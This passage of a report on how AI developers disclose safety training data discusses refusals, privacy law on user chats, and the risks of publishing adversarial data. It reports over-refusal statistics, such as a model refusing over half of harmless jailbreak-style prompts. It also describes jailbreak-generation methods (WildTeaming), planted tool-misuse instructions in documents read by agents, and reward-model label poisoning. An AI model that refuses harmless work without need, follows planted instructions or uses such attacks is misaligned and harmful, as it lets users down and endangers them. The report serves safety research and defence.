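The 32B Think model changed more. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 after Ai2 extended its RL stage from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but have no safety category. *Olmo 3* credits the longer run with better reasoning and instruction following, and describes most other benchmarks as largely unchanged. The gain of almost 15 points in safety may have come from harmful requests among the chat prompts, or the model may have applied what it had learned about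 refusing more consistently as it got better at following instructions. The prompts and logs are public, so someone could check both explanations.

Ai2 also released models trained with RL directly from the base model, with no SFT or DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. That rate rose to 55.7% after RL on general chat, but fell to 35.1% after mathematics, 25.7% after code and 10.3% after instruction following. The cause of these differences can't be determined from the results, because the models also differ in their data and objectives. Still, a model's safety can vary widely when its developer has not trained for it directly.

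### How NVIDIA chose its responses

In Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, the line between refusing and answering is only implicit in the example responses. NVIDIA made it explicit with what *Nemotron 3 Super* calls a response policy framework, which assigns each prompt a response mode before any model writes a response. NVIDIA chooses the mode by combining the prompt's metadata and safety category with the output of small classifiers, which look for signs such as a risk of self-harm, targeting of a demographic group or hidden hostile instructions.

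NVIDIA describes three modes of response. Someone who writes about wanting to die should get supportive resources, such as a helpline. A request for help with a murder should get a refusal and a brief explanation. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a hidden instruction to leak data, the model should summarize the document and ignore the instruction. These distinctions give a developer more control than labelling prompts safe or unsafe, since a flat refusal would be a poor answer to the person who wants to die or the user who wants a summary.

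NVIDIA then generates the response in two steps. It first produces a short reasoning trace about why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply, then an answer that follows from the trace and refers to the policy no more than necessary. Finally, a content-moderation classifier removes any response it flags as unsafe.

The description has enough detail for another group to build something similar but not identical. It leaves out the guidelines behind the modes and the name of the model that wrote the responses, although NVIDIA names such models for most of its other datasets. Two groups could follow the method faithfully and end up with models that refuse quite different requests.

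For its largest model, NVIDIA kept the 45,000 English examples and translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. To check quality, it translated each example back into English and dropped it if its similarity in meaning to the original was below 0.8 (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). This removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. NVIDIA then sampled about 15,000 of the remaining examples per language, which brought the total to roughly 135,000.

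Back-translation can catch garbled sentences, but not responses that are unsuited to the reader's country. A Japanese translation that kept an American helpline number would pass the check, but the number would be useless to someone in Osaka. A jailbreak that depends on English wordplay might also pass and no longer work as a jailbreak. Translating an existing blend takes little effort, but the result keeps the assumptions of the English data and lacks harmful requests specific to other countries.

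It is not entirely clear whether outsiders can download the blend, despite NVIDIA's language about openness. The abstract of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* says that NVIDIA is releasing the training data and recipe along with the models. The list that follows describes the post-training collection as data for "agentic, reasoning, and general model capabilities", and the equivalent collection for Nemotron 3 Super covers "a broad range of agentic capabilities". Neither description mentions safety. NVIDIA also could not simply publish some of Ultra's other training data, because it worked with outside vendors on difficult search tasks and used an internal proprietary dataset for science.

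### Rewarding safe behaviour in RL

The RL data for Olmo 3 Think has no safety category, but NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Super on safety during RL. Two of the model's 21 RL environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) concern safety. One rewards the model for avoiding needless refusals and the other for resisting jailbreaks. To find harder jailbreaks, NVIDIA ran an automated attack on an early version of the model and kept the prompts that worked best.

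Nemotron 3 Ultra adds a specialist teacher model for agents that use tools. In its training tasks, a user makes an ordinary request that requires the agent to read something, such as a support ticket or a résumé. The text contains a planted instruction to misuse another tool, for example by changing or leaking data. A program then checks whether the agent called that tool as the attacker intended. This kind of reward uses no customer data or human preferences and fits in a few lines of code, so it should be among the easiest parts of a safety recipe to share. The attacks are harder to share because they also work against other people's agents.

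A program cannot check most refusals this way, so developers also use reward models. NVIDIA trained and released its own, which can apply written principles on matters such as safety. NVIDIA trained the Super version partly on public preference data and partly on human preferences it had collected more recently. Amazon avoided that expense by using Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download.

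Rufus-Air is a good test of how far a company can get with public components. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight Chinese model, took all 9 million of their SFT examples from 17 public datasets, and commissioned no new human annotation. They noted that none of the first seven training stages explicitly checked final responses for harmful content. The eighth and last stage used the Skywork model to score responses and was meant to make them "concise, helpful, and harmless".

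For this stage they chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built for research on helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, had made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, and the Skywork model could not judge complex instructions reliably, so safety had little to do with the choice. They kept the checkpoint from iteration 29, which had trained on about 22,000 prompts at 768 per batch, less than a third of the set. Chat scores improved, but the benchmarks did not measure harmlessness, so the published results don't show whether the last stage achieved that aim, one of its three.

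The approach let Amazon describe its SFT data in full, because none of it came from Amazon's customers or contractors. But what the model treats as harmful depends on what Skywork's reward model learned and on the models that wrote the public SFT data, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A team that copies the recipe inherits those standards but has no written policy to inspect or change.

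DeepSeek disclosed more about its safety reward than an open-weight release requires. The first public version of its R1 paper, in January 2025, mentioned a harmlessness reward that covered both the reasoning and the answer, but gave no details of the data behind it. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), added those details. DeepSeek had collected 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses, labelled each response safe or unsafe under set guidelines, and trained a reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. This model scores each response separately, unlike the pairwise reward models described earlier.

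The paper also includes a safety evaluation, which rates the model's own safety as moderate and finds that an external filtering system improves it. Gibney reported in the *Nature* news story *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (2025) that the team had clarified its training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. Peer review seems to have prompted some of the disclosure, though Gibney's report does not establish that a reviewer asked specifically about the safety reward model. Reviewers can ask for a description of the data, but the description DeepSeek gave of its 106,000 labelled examples is not enough to train another model.

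### Who released which ingredient

By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open only in their weights, which anyone may download and modify. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data and trained the models to reason about its policies before answering. OpenAI did not release the safety prompts, the responses or the reward used in training.

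The table compares the releases on the ingredients that matter most for safety.

| Recipe | Safety prompts | Safety responses | Reward for safety | Code and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Released | Released | No safety category in Think's RL data | Code, logs and all checkpoints |
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | Four sources named for the core; additions described | Method described; absent from the descriptions of released data | Reward model and most of Super's RL environments released | Recipe, base and final models |
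| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Same four sources named | SFT collection released | No safety stage in RL | Final model |
| Rufus-Air | None in SFT; public prompts in the last stage | No safety category | Public model from Skywork | Settings and software versions documented |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Number disclosed | Labelling described | Training described | Final models |
| gpt-oss | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Final models |

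Business interests probably explain some of this pattern. NVIDIA sells chips, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that on NVIDIA hardware the model produces text up to 5.9 times as fast as a comparable open model. A free model that runs well on NVIDIA's chips gives people a reason to buy them. NVIDIA therefore has little reason to withhold 45,000 safety examples from competitors, so if the blend is missing from its releases, competition is unlikely to be the main cause. Legal caution, the risk of publishing jailbreaks, or a lack of demand would be more plausible.

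Amazon rents out computing power, and Rufus-Air uses Amazon's cloud to run the code its agents write, so teams that adopt the recipe could become customers. Ai2, as a non-profit, benefits when other researchers use its work, and a partial release would be much less useful to them. Publication in *Nature* gave DeepSeek scientific credibility that a technical report on its own website could not.

OpenAI gains developers, including competitors, who build on its models. Yang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to write 4.9 million chat responses for Nemotron-Cascade 2. OpenAI also sells access to closed models, whose safety data may overlap with the data for gpt-oss. If so, releasing the gpt-oss data would reveal part of how OpenAI trains its commercial products, a drawback that Ai2 did not face with Olmo 3.

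## User conversations as training data, and the privacy law that restricts releasing them

Ai2, NVIDIA and Amazon could name the sources of most of their safety prompts because those prompts came from public datasets. A company with a popular chatbot can also draw on its own users' conversations. There is probably a stronger legal reason to keep these conversations private than any other part of a safety recipe.

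### What real conversations add

Real users make harmful requests that a developer's staff and contractors don't think of when inventing their own. For example, someone may split a scam into five messages that each look like ordinary office work. "How many of these pills are too many?" could come from a careful patient or from someone planning an overdose, and the model may need the rest of the conversation to tell which. Logs also contain harmless requests that nobody expected a safety system to block. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024), an analysis of Claude conversations, found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had sometimes flagged questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

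People in distress are especially hard to imitate. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot called Ash, notes that language models simulating users tend to be unrealistically agreeable, and that small sets of test prompts can miss rare but serious failures. Ash's developers trained a separate guardrail to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, using real usage instead of invented examples. The study checked the whole system against 20,000 real conversations.

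It is less clear how much user conversations improve the safety of a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists safety among the benefits of training on users' content, but gives no measurement. Tulu 3 scored slightly higher on safety when trained without WildChat, so adding real conversations in bulk does not necessarily help. The useful conversations are probably those where the model made a mistake, and a developer has to find them first.

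### From the chat window into the training set

Suppose a parent asks Gemini how much paracetamol a two-year-old can safely take. The parent gives the child's name, weight and kidney condition, and mentions that the grandmother takes opioids. Gemini refuses to answer.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google saves the parent's chat for 18 months by default if the Keep Activity setting is on. Human reviewers read some chats, and Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to reviewers at outside companies. The reviewers judge whether a response was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. A reviewer might write a short answer that tells the parent to call a pharmacist about the kidney condition. Google does not describe the format of its training data, but the new answer could become an SFT example, or the chosen response in a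 preference pair with the refusal as the rejected one. Even if the parent deletes the chat, Google can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar arrangements. The table combines their terms with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When consumer chats can enter training | By default, unless the user opts out | If the user's training setting is on | If Keep Activity is on |
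| How long the company keeps them | "Certain data", with no period given | Up to 5 years, de-identified | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review |
| Chats that stay out of training | Temporary Chat | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| What happens if the user sends feedback | The whole conversation may enter training, even after an opt-out | Anthropic keeps the related data for 5 years | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off |

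Anthropic introduced its training setting in 2025, and its *Updates to our consumer terms* gave existing users until October 8 of that year to choose. Opting out keeps a user's data out of future training runs, but runs in progress still use it and Anthropic's existing models keep what they have learned from it. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they opt in, a rule that has covered its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) since March 2023, according to OpenAI's *Your data*.

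Safety teams have some extra freedom to use the conversations that matter most for safety. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Its 2025 consumer terms also allowed it to train on flagged chats to improve harm detection or advance safety research, even if the user had opted out of training.

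De-identification is the weakest step for anyone who might want to publish the data. OpenAI says it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in training data, which is less than removing all of it. Disconnecting the Gemini chat from the parent's account would leave the child's name and illness in the text. Even reading chats inside the companies' own systems is contentious. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review conversations without consent.

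### Why permission to train is not permission to publish

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people in the EU even when the company handling their data is elsewhere. It requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. For training on typed chats, Google relies mainly on "legitimate interests", which means it weighs its own and others' interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Google asks for consent before using audio and live recordings to improve its services.

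That basis does not easily cover publication. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may reuse it only for compatible ones, unless the person consents or a specific law allows it. Compatibility depends partly on whether people would expect the new use, how it could affect them and how sensitive the data is. The parent might expect Google to use the chat to improve Gemini, but would hardly expect strangers to be able to download it. The GDPR does treat scientific research as a compatible purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards, but these are hard to enforce on a file that anyone can copy.

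The rules are stricter for special categories of data, which include health, sex life, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. A company may process such data only under a short list of exceptions, which includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. A parent cannot give that consent for a grandmother whose prescription also appears in the chat. This problem already arises when companies train on such conversations, but publishing them is much harder to defend because every reader becomes a recipient of the data. The problem is worst for conversations with people in distress, which are full of health data and among the most valuable for safety.

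People can also ask a company to erase their data. Google can delete its own copy of a published chat, but it cannot recall thousands of downloaded copies, so a mistake in de-identification may be permanent. The right to erasure does not itself make publication illegal, because the GDPR requires only that a company that has published personal data take reasonable steps to tell others about the request.

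The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data with the names replaced by codes need not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The ruling could help a company share chats with one university under contract, but it helps much less with publication, because the readers would include neighbours and colleagues who might recognise the user.

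### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A company that cannot release conversations might still want to release a model trained on them, such as a reward model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its Opinion 28/2024 how to judge whether such a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract that data from the model or that a user could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide this case by case, taking into account the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

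A developer that claims anonymity therefore needs evidence. The Board mentions testing the model against known attacks. These include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data, and attempts to make the model reproduce the text. A reward model outputs a number, so extracting the parent's message from it would probably be harder than extracting it from a chatbot. Someone who already had the message might still learn from the score that Google had trained on it. The Opinion does not address several relevant questions, including special-category data and compatible purposes, so a developer that passes the anonymity test may still have to show that the original training was lawful.

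### Twenty million conversations in court

The most detailed public argument about de-identified chat logs comes from a copyright case. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and asked for logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing those articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later centred on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business customers.

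In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify the whole sample and hand it over. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes Wang's reasoning that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order, which limits who may see evidence, were inadequate. OpenAI replied that its process removes identifying details but can leave other private information in place. *OpenAI slams court order* recounts the company's example of a *Washington Post* reporter who uses ChatGPT to help prepare an article.

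OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the proposal on January 5, 2026 and upheld Wang's orders, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Three protections supported the result: the removal of identifying details, the protective order and the size of the sample. OpenAI retains tens of billions of logs, according to the National Law Review, so the sample of 20 million is a tiny share. Anthropic's offer to produce five million records in another copyright case was a loose precedent.

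Ten days later, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. A developer that prepares chats for release must also decide how much to remove. If it deletes every name, place, date and quotation, an ambiguous request may lose most of the details that would help a reader interpret it.

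On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The parties were to settle the privacy arrangements in a confidential conference, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They allege that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own use before the Times sued, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI can de-identify chats on a large scale. In November 2026 the court had still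 not ruled on summary judgment, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

These orders let a limited group of lawyers and experts read chats, under threat of punishment for misuse. They also concern US rules of evidence, which give considerable weight to an opponent's need to see documents. They therefore don't support publishing chats. Techdirt doubts that de-identification would protect people even with these limits. It points to a chat that *The Washington Post* had found in a much smaller collection, in which a user asked for help with a police complaint and gave so many details about their family that removing the account name would hardly hide their identity. Such cases are inevitable in a large release. If one chat in ten contained an identifying detail and software caught 99% of those details, a release of 20 million would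 still expose identifying details in 20,000 chats.

### WildChat and the limits of consent

A developer can also ask for permission to publish before the conversation starts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues did this for *WildChat* (2024). They offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website, with no account required, to people who agreed to let the researchers collect and release their chats. In about a year they gathered a million conversations from roughly 200,000 internet addresses. They used software to remove personal details and replaced the addresses with coded versions, but kept each user's country and state.

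WildChat is useful for safety research because it contains many toxic messages. Automated classifiers marked more than 10% of user messages as toxic. But the researchers put the conversations with toxic content behind an access request, so the version anyone can download has about 838,000 conversations and lacks much of the material safety researchers would want most. WildChat's users also chose to take part, and *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cautions that such collections may not represent typical users or uses. People may be less likely to mention suicidal thoughts if they know the chat will be public. Those who want free, anonymous access to GPT-4 may also be more likely to test its limits.

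Consent also did not stop people from revealing personal details. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat conversations. A person who pastes in a letter to translate may forget that it has an address at the top. The study also found sensitive disclosures, such as drug habits and sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers would miss. A user who accepts a general notice has not specifically agreed to publish a particular letter, and the person who wrote the letter may not have agreed to anything.

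Paying people for their chats can attract a different group of users. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people sold researchers access to their existing ChatGPT or Gemini histories through the company Measure Protocol. They had written these conversations before deciding to share them, which avoids some of WildChat's distortion. But the researchers kept the de-identified chats on restricted systems and published only aggregate results, so other research groups could not train models on the chats.

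### What the substitutes lose

The simplest substitute is a rewrite. A model changes the parent's message to describe another child with a different illness, but keeps the question and the conditions that led Gemini to refuse. The remaining details, taken together, could still identify someone. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether an attacker with some background knowledge could recover facts from sanitized text. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions. The researchers also tested rewritten text, and concluded that removing obvious identifiers makes a dataset seem more private than it is.

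Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one conversation. A randomized procedure $M$, such as training a model or publishing a count, satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if for every set of possible results $S$

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the parent's chat is in the data. Ignoring $\delta$, at $\varepsilon = 1$ no result can raise that above 73%. At $\varepsilon = 6$ the maximum is 99.8%, so the guarantee is very weak, although real attacks usually fall far short of that maximum. The guarantee also weakens if one person contributes several conversations. With ten chats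 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each, the bound for that person is $\varepsilon = 5$.

To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before updating the parameters. The noise makes learning less efficient. In 2025, Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, entirely with differential privacy, at an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. VaultGemma performed about as well as models trained without it roughly five years earlier.

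Differential privacy reduces a model's performance far less when it is applied only in post-training. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Kairouz and colleagues at Google used it to train a generator on real users' requests. The generator then wrote new requests, and the researchers selected a set whose mix of topics resembled that of the real ones. Models trained on these synthetic requests did about as well as models trained on the real requests. A company could publish such a set with a guarantee that no single conversation had much influence on it.

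Those tests measured general instruction following, but safety data depends more on rare cases. Differential privacy makes rare cases hard to preserve because it limits the influence of each conversation. For example, to publish the number of chats that use a particular jailbreak, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. That noise would make no practical difference if 3,000 people had used the jailbreak, but if only three had, readers could not tell whether anyone had used it. Differential privacy should therefore work better for common needless refusals than for a new attack that only a few people have discovered.

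Aggregate summaries leave out the individual examples. Anthropic's Clio has a model summarize each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries, and has a model describe each group. It drops groups that are too small, then checks for any remaining private information. On about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. But nobody can train a model directly on a description such as "users asking about combat in role-playing games". *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also points out that Clio covers only people who use Anthropic's app and leaves out businesses that reach Claude through its API.

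A description can still be a good starting point for new training data. Anthropic's staff could write and publish 500 questions about dragons and goblins that no customer had asked. The set would miss odd phrasings and details that only real players think of, but it would help train another model to avoid the same mistake. This may be the way to share what a company has learned from its users' harmless requests with the least risk to their privacy.

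### What the law forbids and what it makes costly

In the EU, a company would very probably break the law if it published identifiable chats collected under ordinary consumer terms, especially chats about health or sex. The company could not solve this with money alone, because it would need permission from the users and often from the people they wrote about. The United States has no equivalent general federal privacy law, but a company that published chats after promising to protect them could face legal action for deceiving its customers.

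Most other options are legal but expensive. A company can pay people to donate conversations, test whether a de-identified dataset is really anonymous, generate synthetic requests with differential privacy, or let outside researchers work with logs on its own systems. Strauss and colleagues favour the last option, a form of structured access, and add that companies would probably need some protection from liability for what researchers find.

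Much of the rest of a safety training recipe is largely unrestricted by privacy law. The law does not stop a company from publishing prompts that its staff wrote about invented people, the policy behind its refusals, or the share of its safety data that came from users, so a company that withholds these has other reasons for doing so.

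## Adversarial training data and the security risk of publishing it

Even where privacy law allows publication, developers may withhold hostile prompts because examples that teach a model to resist misuse could also help someone misuse it. The risk depends on which parts of an example the developer publishes and whether attackers could easily get the same material elsewhere.

### What an adversarial example contains

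A model trained only on blunt harmful requests can still comply with the same requests in disguise, so its training data needs jailbreaks too. One prompt in WildJailbreak, the dataset published with *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is a request for a woman's therapy notes, disguised as research on memory recovery to which she has consented. For preference training, the example would also need a harmful answer marked as rejected, such as a filled-in table of her sessions, and a safe answer marked as chosen, such as a refusal that explains why the notes are private.

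The harmful answer is often the hardest part of a training record to get, because well-trained models refuse to write it. In *Safer-Instruct*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) avoided this problem by collecting existing texts, such as hate speech and posts about illegal activities, and training a model to guess what prompt might have produced each one. GPT-4 then wrote the safe answers, which gave them 10,254 complete records. A developer with a helpful-only model can instead use it to write the harmful answers, which will probably fit the prompts better and may be much more dangerous.

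### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

Researchers at Ai2 and several universities developed WildTeaming, which collects jailbreak tactics from real users and recombines them. They began with conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. After finding 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, they had GPT-4 search the whole set for those tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

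These prompts combined about six tactics each, while those in a sample from Anthropic's HH-RLHF combined fewer than two. To make a new jailbreak, a model rewrites a direct harmful request using several randomly chosen tactics. Two filters then discard rewrites that are off-topic or no longer harmful.

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts with responses, in four types.

| Prompt type | Examples | Response |
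|---|---|---|
| Direct and harmful | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Direct and harmless, but similar to a harmful request | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Jailbreak with a harmful request | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Jailbreak style with a harmless request | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. The dataset pairs harmful prompts only with refusals, so it suits supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and contains no rejected harmful answers.

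To test it, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples from which they had removed refusals, then repeated the training with different safety data added. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Safety data added | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with harmful jailbreaks | Refused harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
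| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, direct prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training on direct requests did little to help the model resist jailbreaks, and without harmless examples in the training data, it refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Older public data, including HH-RLHF, barely helped. The researchers suspect this is because the chosen response in a preference pair only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can be a poor example to imitate.

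The amount of data also mattered. Training on 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but raising the rate of satisfactory responses above 95% took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. That rate averages the model's success at resisting harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The model's general ability changed little.

The researchers planned to put WildJailbreak behind a content warning and restrict it to people with a valid research reason. Such restrictions can be easy to get past. Anyone who accepts Ai2's guidelines and fills in a form automatically gets access to one of the models trained on the dataset, according to Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak*. Part of the dataset is also in the Tulu 3 training data, which anyone can download. Dziri (2024), in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, lists the WildTeaming code as released, so outsiders have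 a tool for making new jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's 2022 release

Two years earlier, Anthropic had published a dataset that did include harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness. It then published 38,961 of the attacks on GitHub without access restrictions. Each record has the full conversation, the worker's rating of the attack's success and an automated harmlessness score.

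Ganguli and colleagues listed their reasons for and against publishing their data. They wanted to encourage a norm of sharing, so that developers would learn about each other's safety failures sooner. Others could use the data to build safety classifiers or automate red teaming, and a smaller public dataset of the same kind had already proved useful. Many research groups also could not have afforded to make such a dataset themselves, because the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and staff time and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

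They also saw risks in publishing the data. Someone could use it to train a harmful model or find unknown weaknesses in deployed systems. Personal information might have slipped through their filter, and the content could upset readers. They also worried that people would pick out the worst answers and give Anthropic bad press. That last concern has little to do with security, but it probably influences any company deciding whether to publish its model's failures.

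Anthropic did not release the classifier that produced the harmlessness scores, and the dataset did not include every attack the company knew about. For example, its staff had found that the model would produce offensive content when asked to play a malevolent character, and they described this in the paper. Anthropic has since been more guarded with some of its data, and has not published the training data for its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs.

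### Four ways publication could do harm

Rejected answers can be dangerous to publish. If a model trained only to be helpful writes the "bad" answer to a question about weapons, that answer may contain correct instructions. The 2022 release probably carried less of this risk because its models were much weaker than today's, although the crowdworkers generally lacked the expertise to judge whether a technical answer was right. The danger also depends on the subject, since a published insult gives attackers nothing they could not have written themselves.

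Someone can also reverse the preference labels, so that training pushes the model towards the unsafe answer. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven others. *SAFER* (2025) reports a subtler form of tampering, in which flipping 5% of the labels or fewer can damage a reward model's judgment of safety while leaving its judgment of chat largely intact. But if 1,000 pairs are enough, withholding a file of 100,000 offers limited protection, because an attacker could probably write or generate 1,000 without it.

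Training data can also show an attacker where a model's defences are weak. Anyone who knew that a model had been trained only on WildJailbreak's direct prompts could guess that jailbreaks would work on it, and they did work 57.5% of the time. The 2022 data has similar gaps, such as containing no attacks that ask for harmful code. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that published safety data may help attackers find the boundaries between categories.

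Adversarial training data is only an approximate guide to a model's weaknesses, because models with identical post-training can break on different jailbreaks. An attacker can find an open-weight model's weaknesses by testing it directly. Knowing the training data would be more useful against a closed model, whose developer may notice repeated attempts and block the attacker's account.

Public prompts also lose their value as a test once they enter other developers' training data. Even training on similar prompts can make a model look safer than it is. The model trained on all of WildJailbreak complied with 1.7% of new jailbreaks made by the same method, but 14.0% of the human-written ones in Do-Anything-Now. This can mislead developers and their customers, though it does not directly help attackers. A developer can avoid most of this problem by publishing the training prompts and keeping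 a separate test set private.

### Material that is illegal to hold or unsafe to write

Some training examples are illegal or dangerous to keep, even if they are never published. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so a developer cannot simply collect them to train a safety filter. Correct instructions for a biological weapon would be dangerous even on a company's internal servers, since an employee could leak them or a hacker could steal them.

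Writing and reading abusive material can also harm the people who do it. Anthropic let its crowdworkers choose their own topics and let the people who reviewed the conversations skip any they found disturbing. In a survey, 15 reviewers rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and their experience may not apply to workers who cannot choose what they see.

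NVIDIA used synthetic data to fill some of these gaps in Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a small open-weight model that classifies prompts, images and responses as safe or unsafe. Singh and colleagues describe an eight-stage pipeline, from collecting seed material to labelling the finished examples. It adds examples to categories where real data is scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce. They used it mainly to generate refusals and jailbreak patterns. An example that pairs a forbidden request with a refusal can train the classifier to recognize the request without anyone having to write the forbidden answer.

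Synthetic data still poses some legal and security problems. Many countries also ban computer-generated sexual images of children, and generated weapon instructions are dangerous if they are correct. A classifier only has to recognize this kind of text, so it may not need correct instructions, and a developer could deliberately use examples that would not work. NVIDIA released the model's weights, its data pipeline and a safety dataset, but withheld some of the training and evaluation data because of licensing and privacy restrictions. The published results do not show how much the synthetic examples improved the classifier.

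### The argument from computer security

Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, and design it to stay secure as long as the key is secret. By that standard, a model that is safe only while its training data stays hidden is not very safe. Software security researchers similarly have a tradition of publishing vulnerabilities, usually after giving the maker time to fix them.

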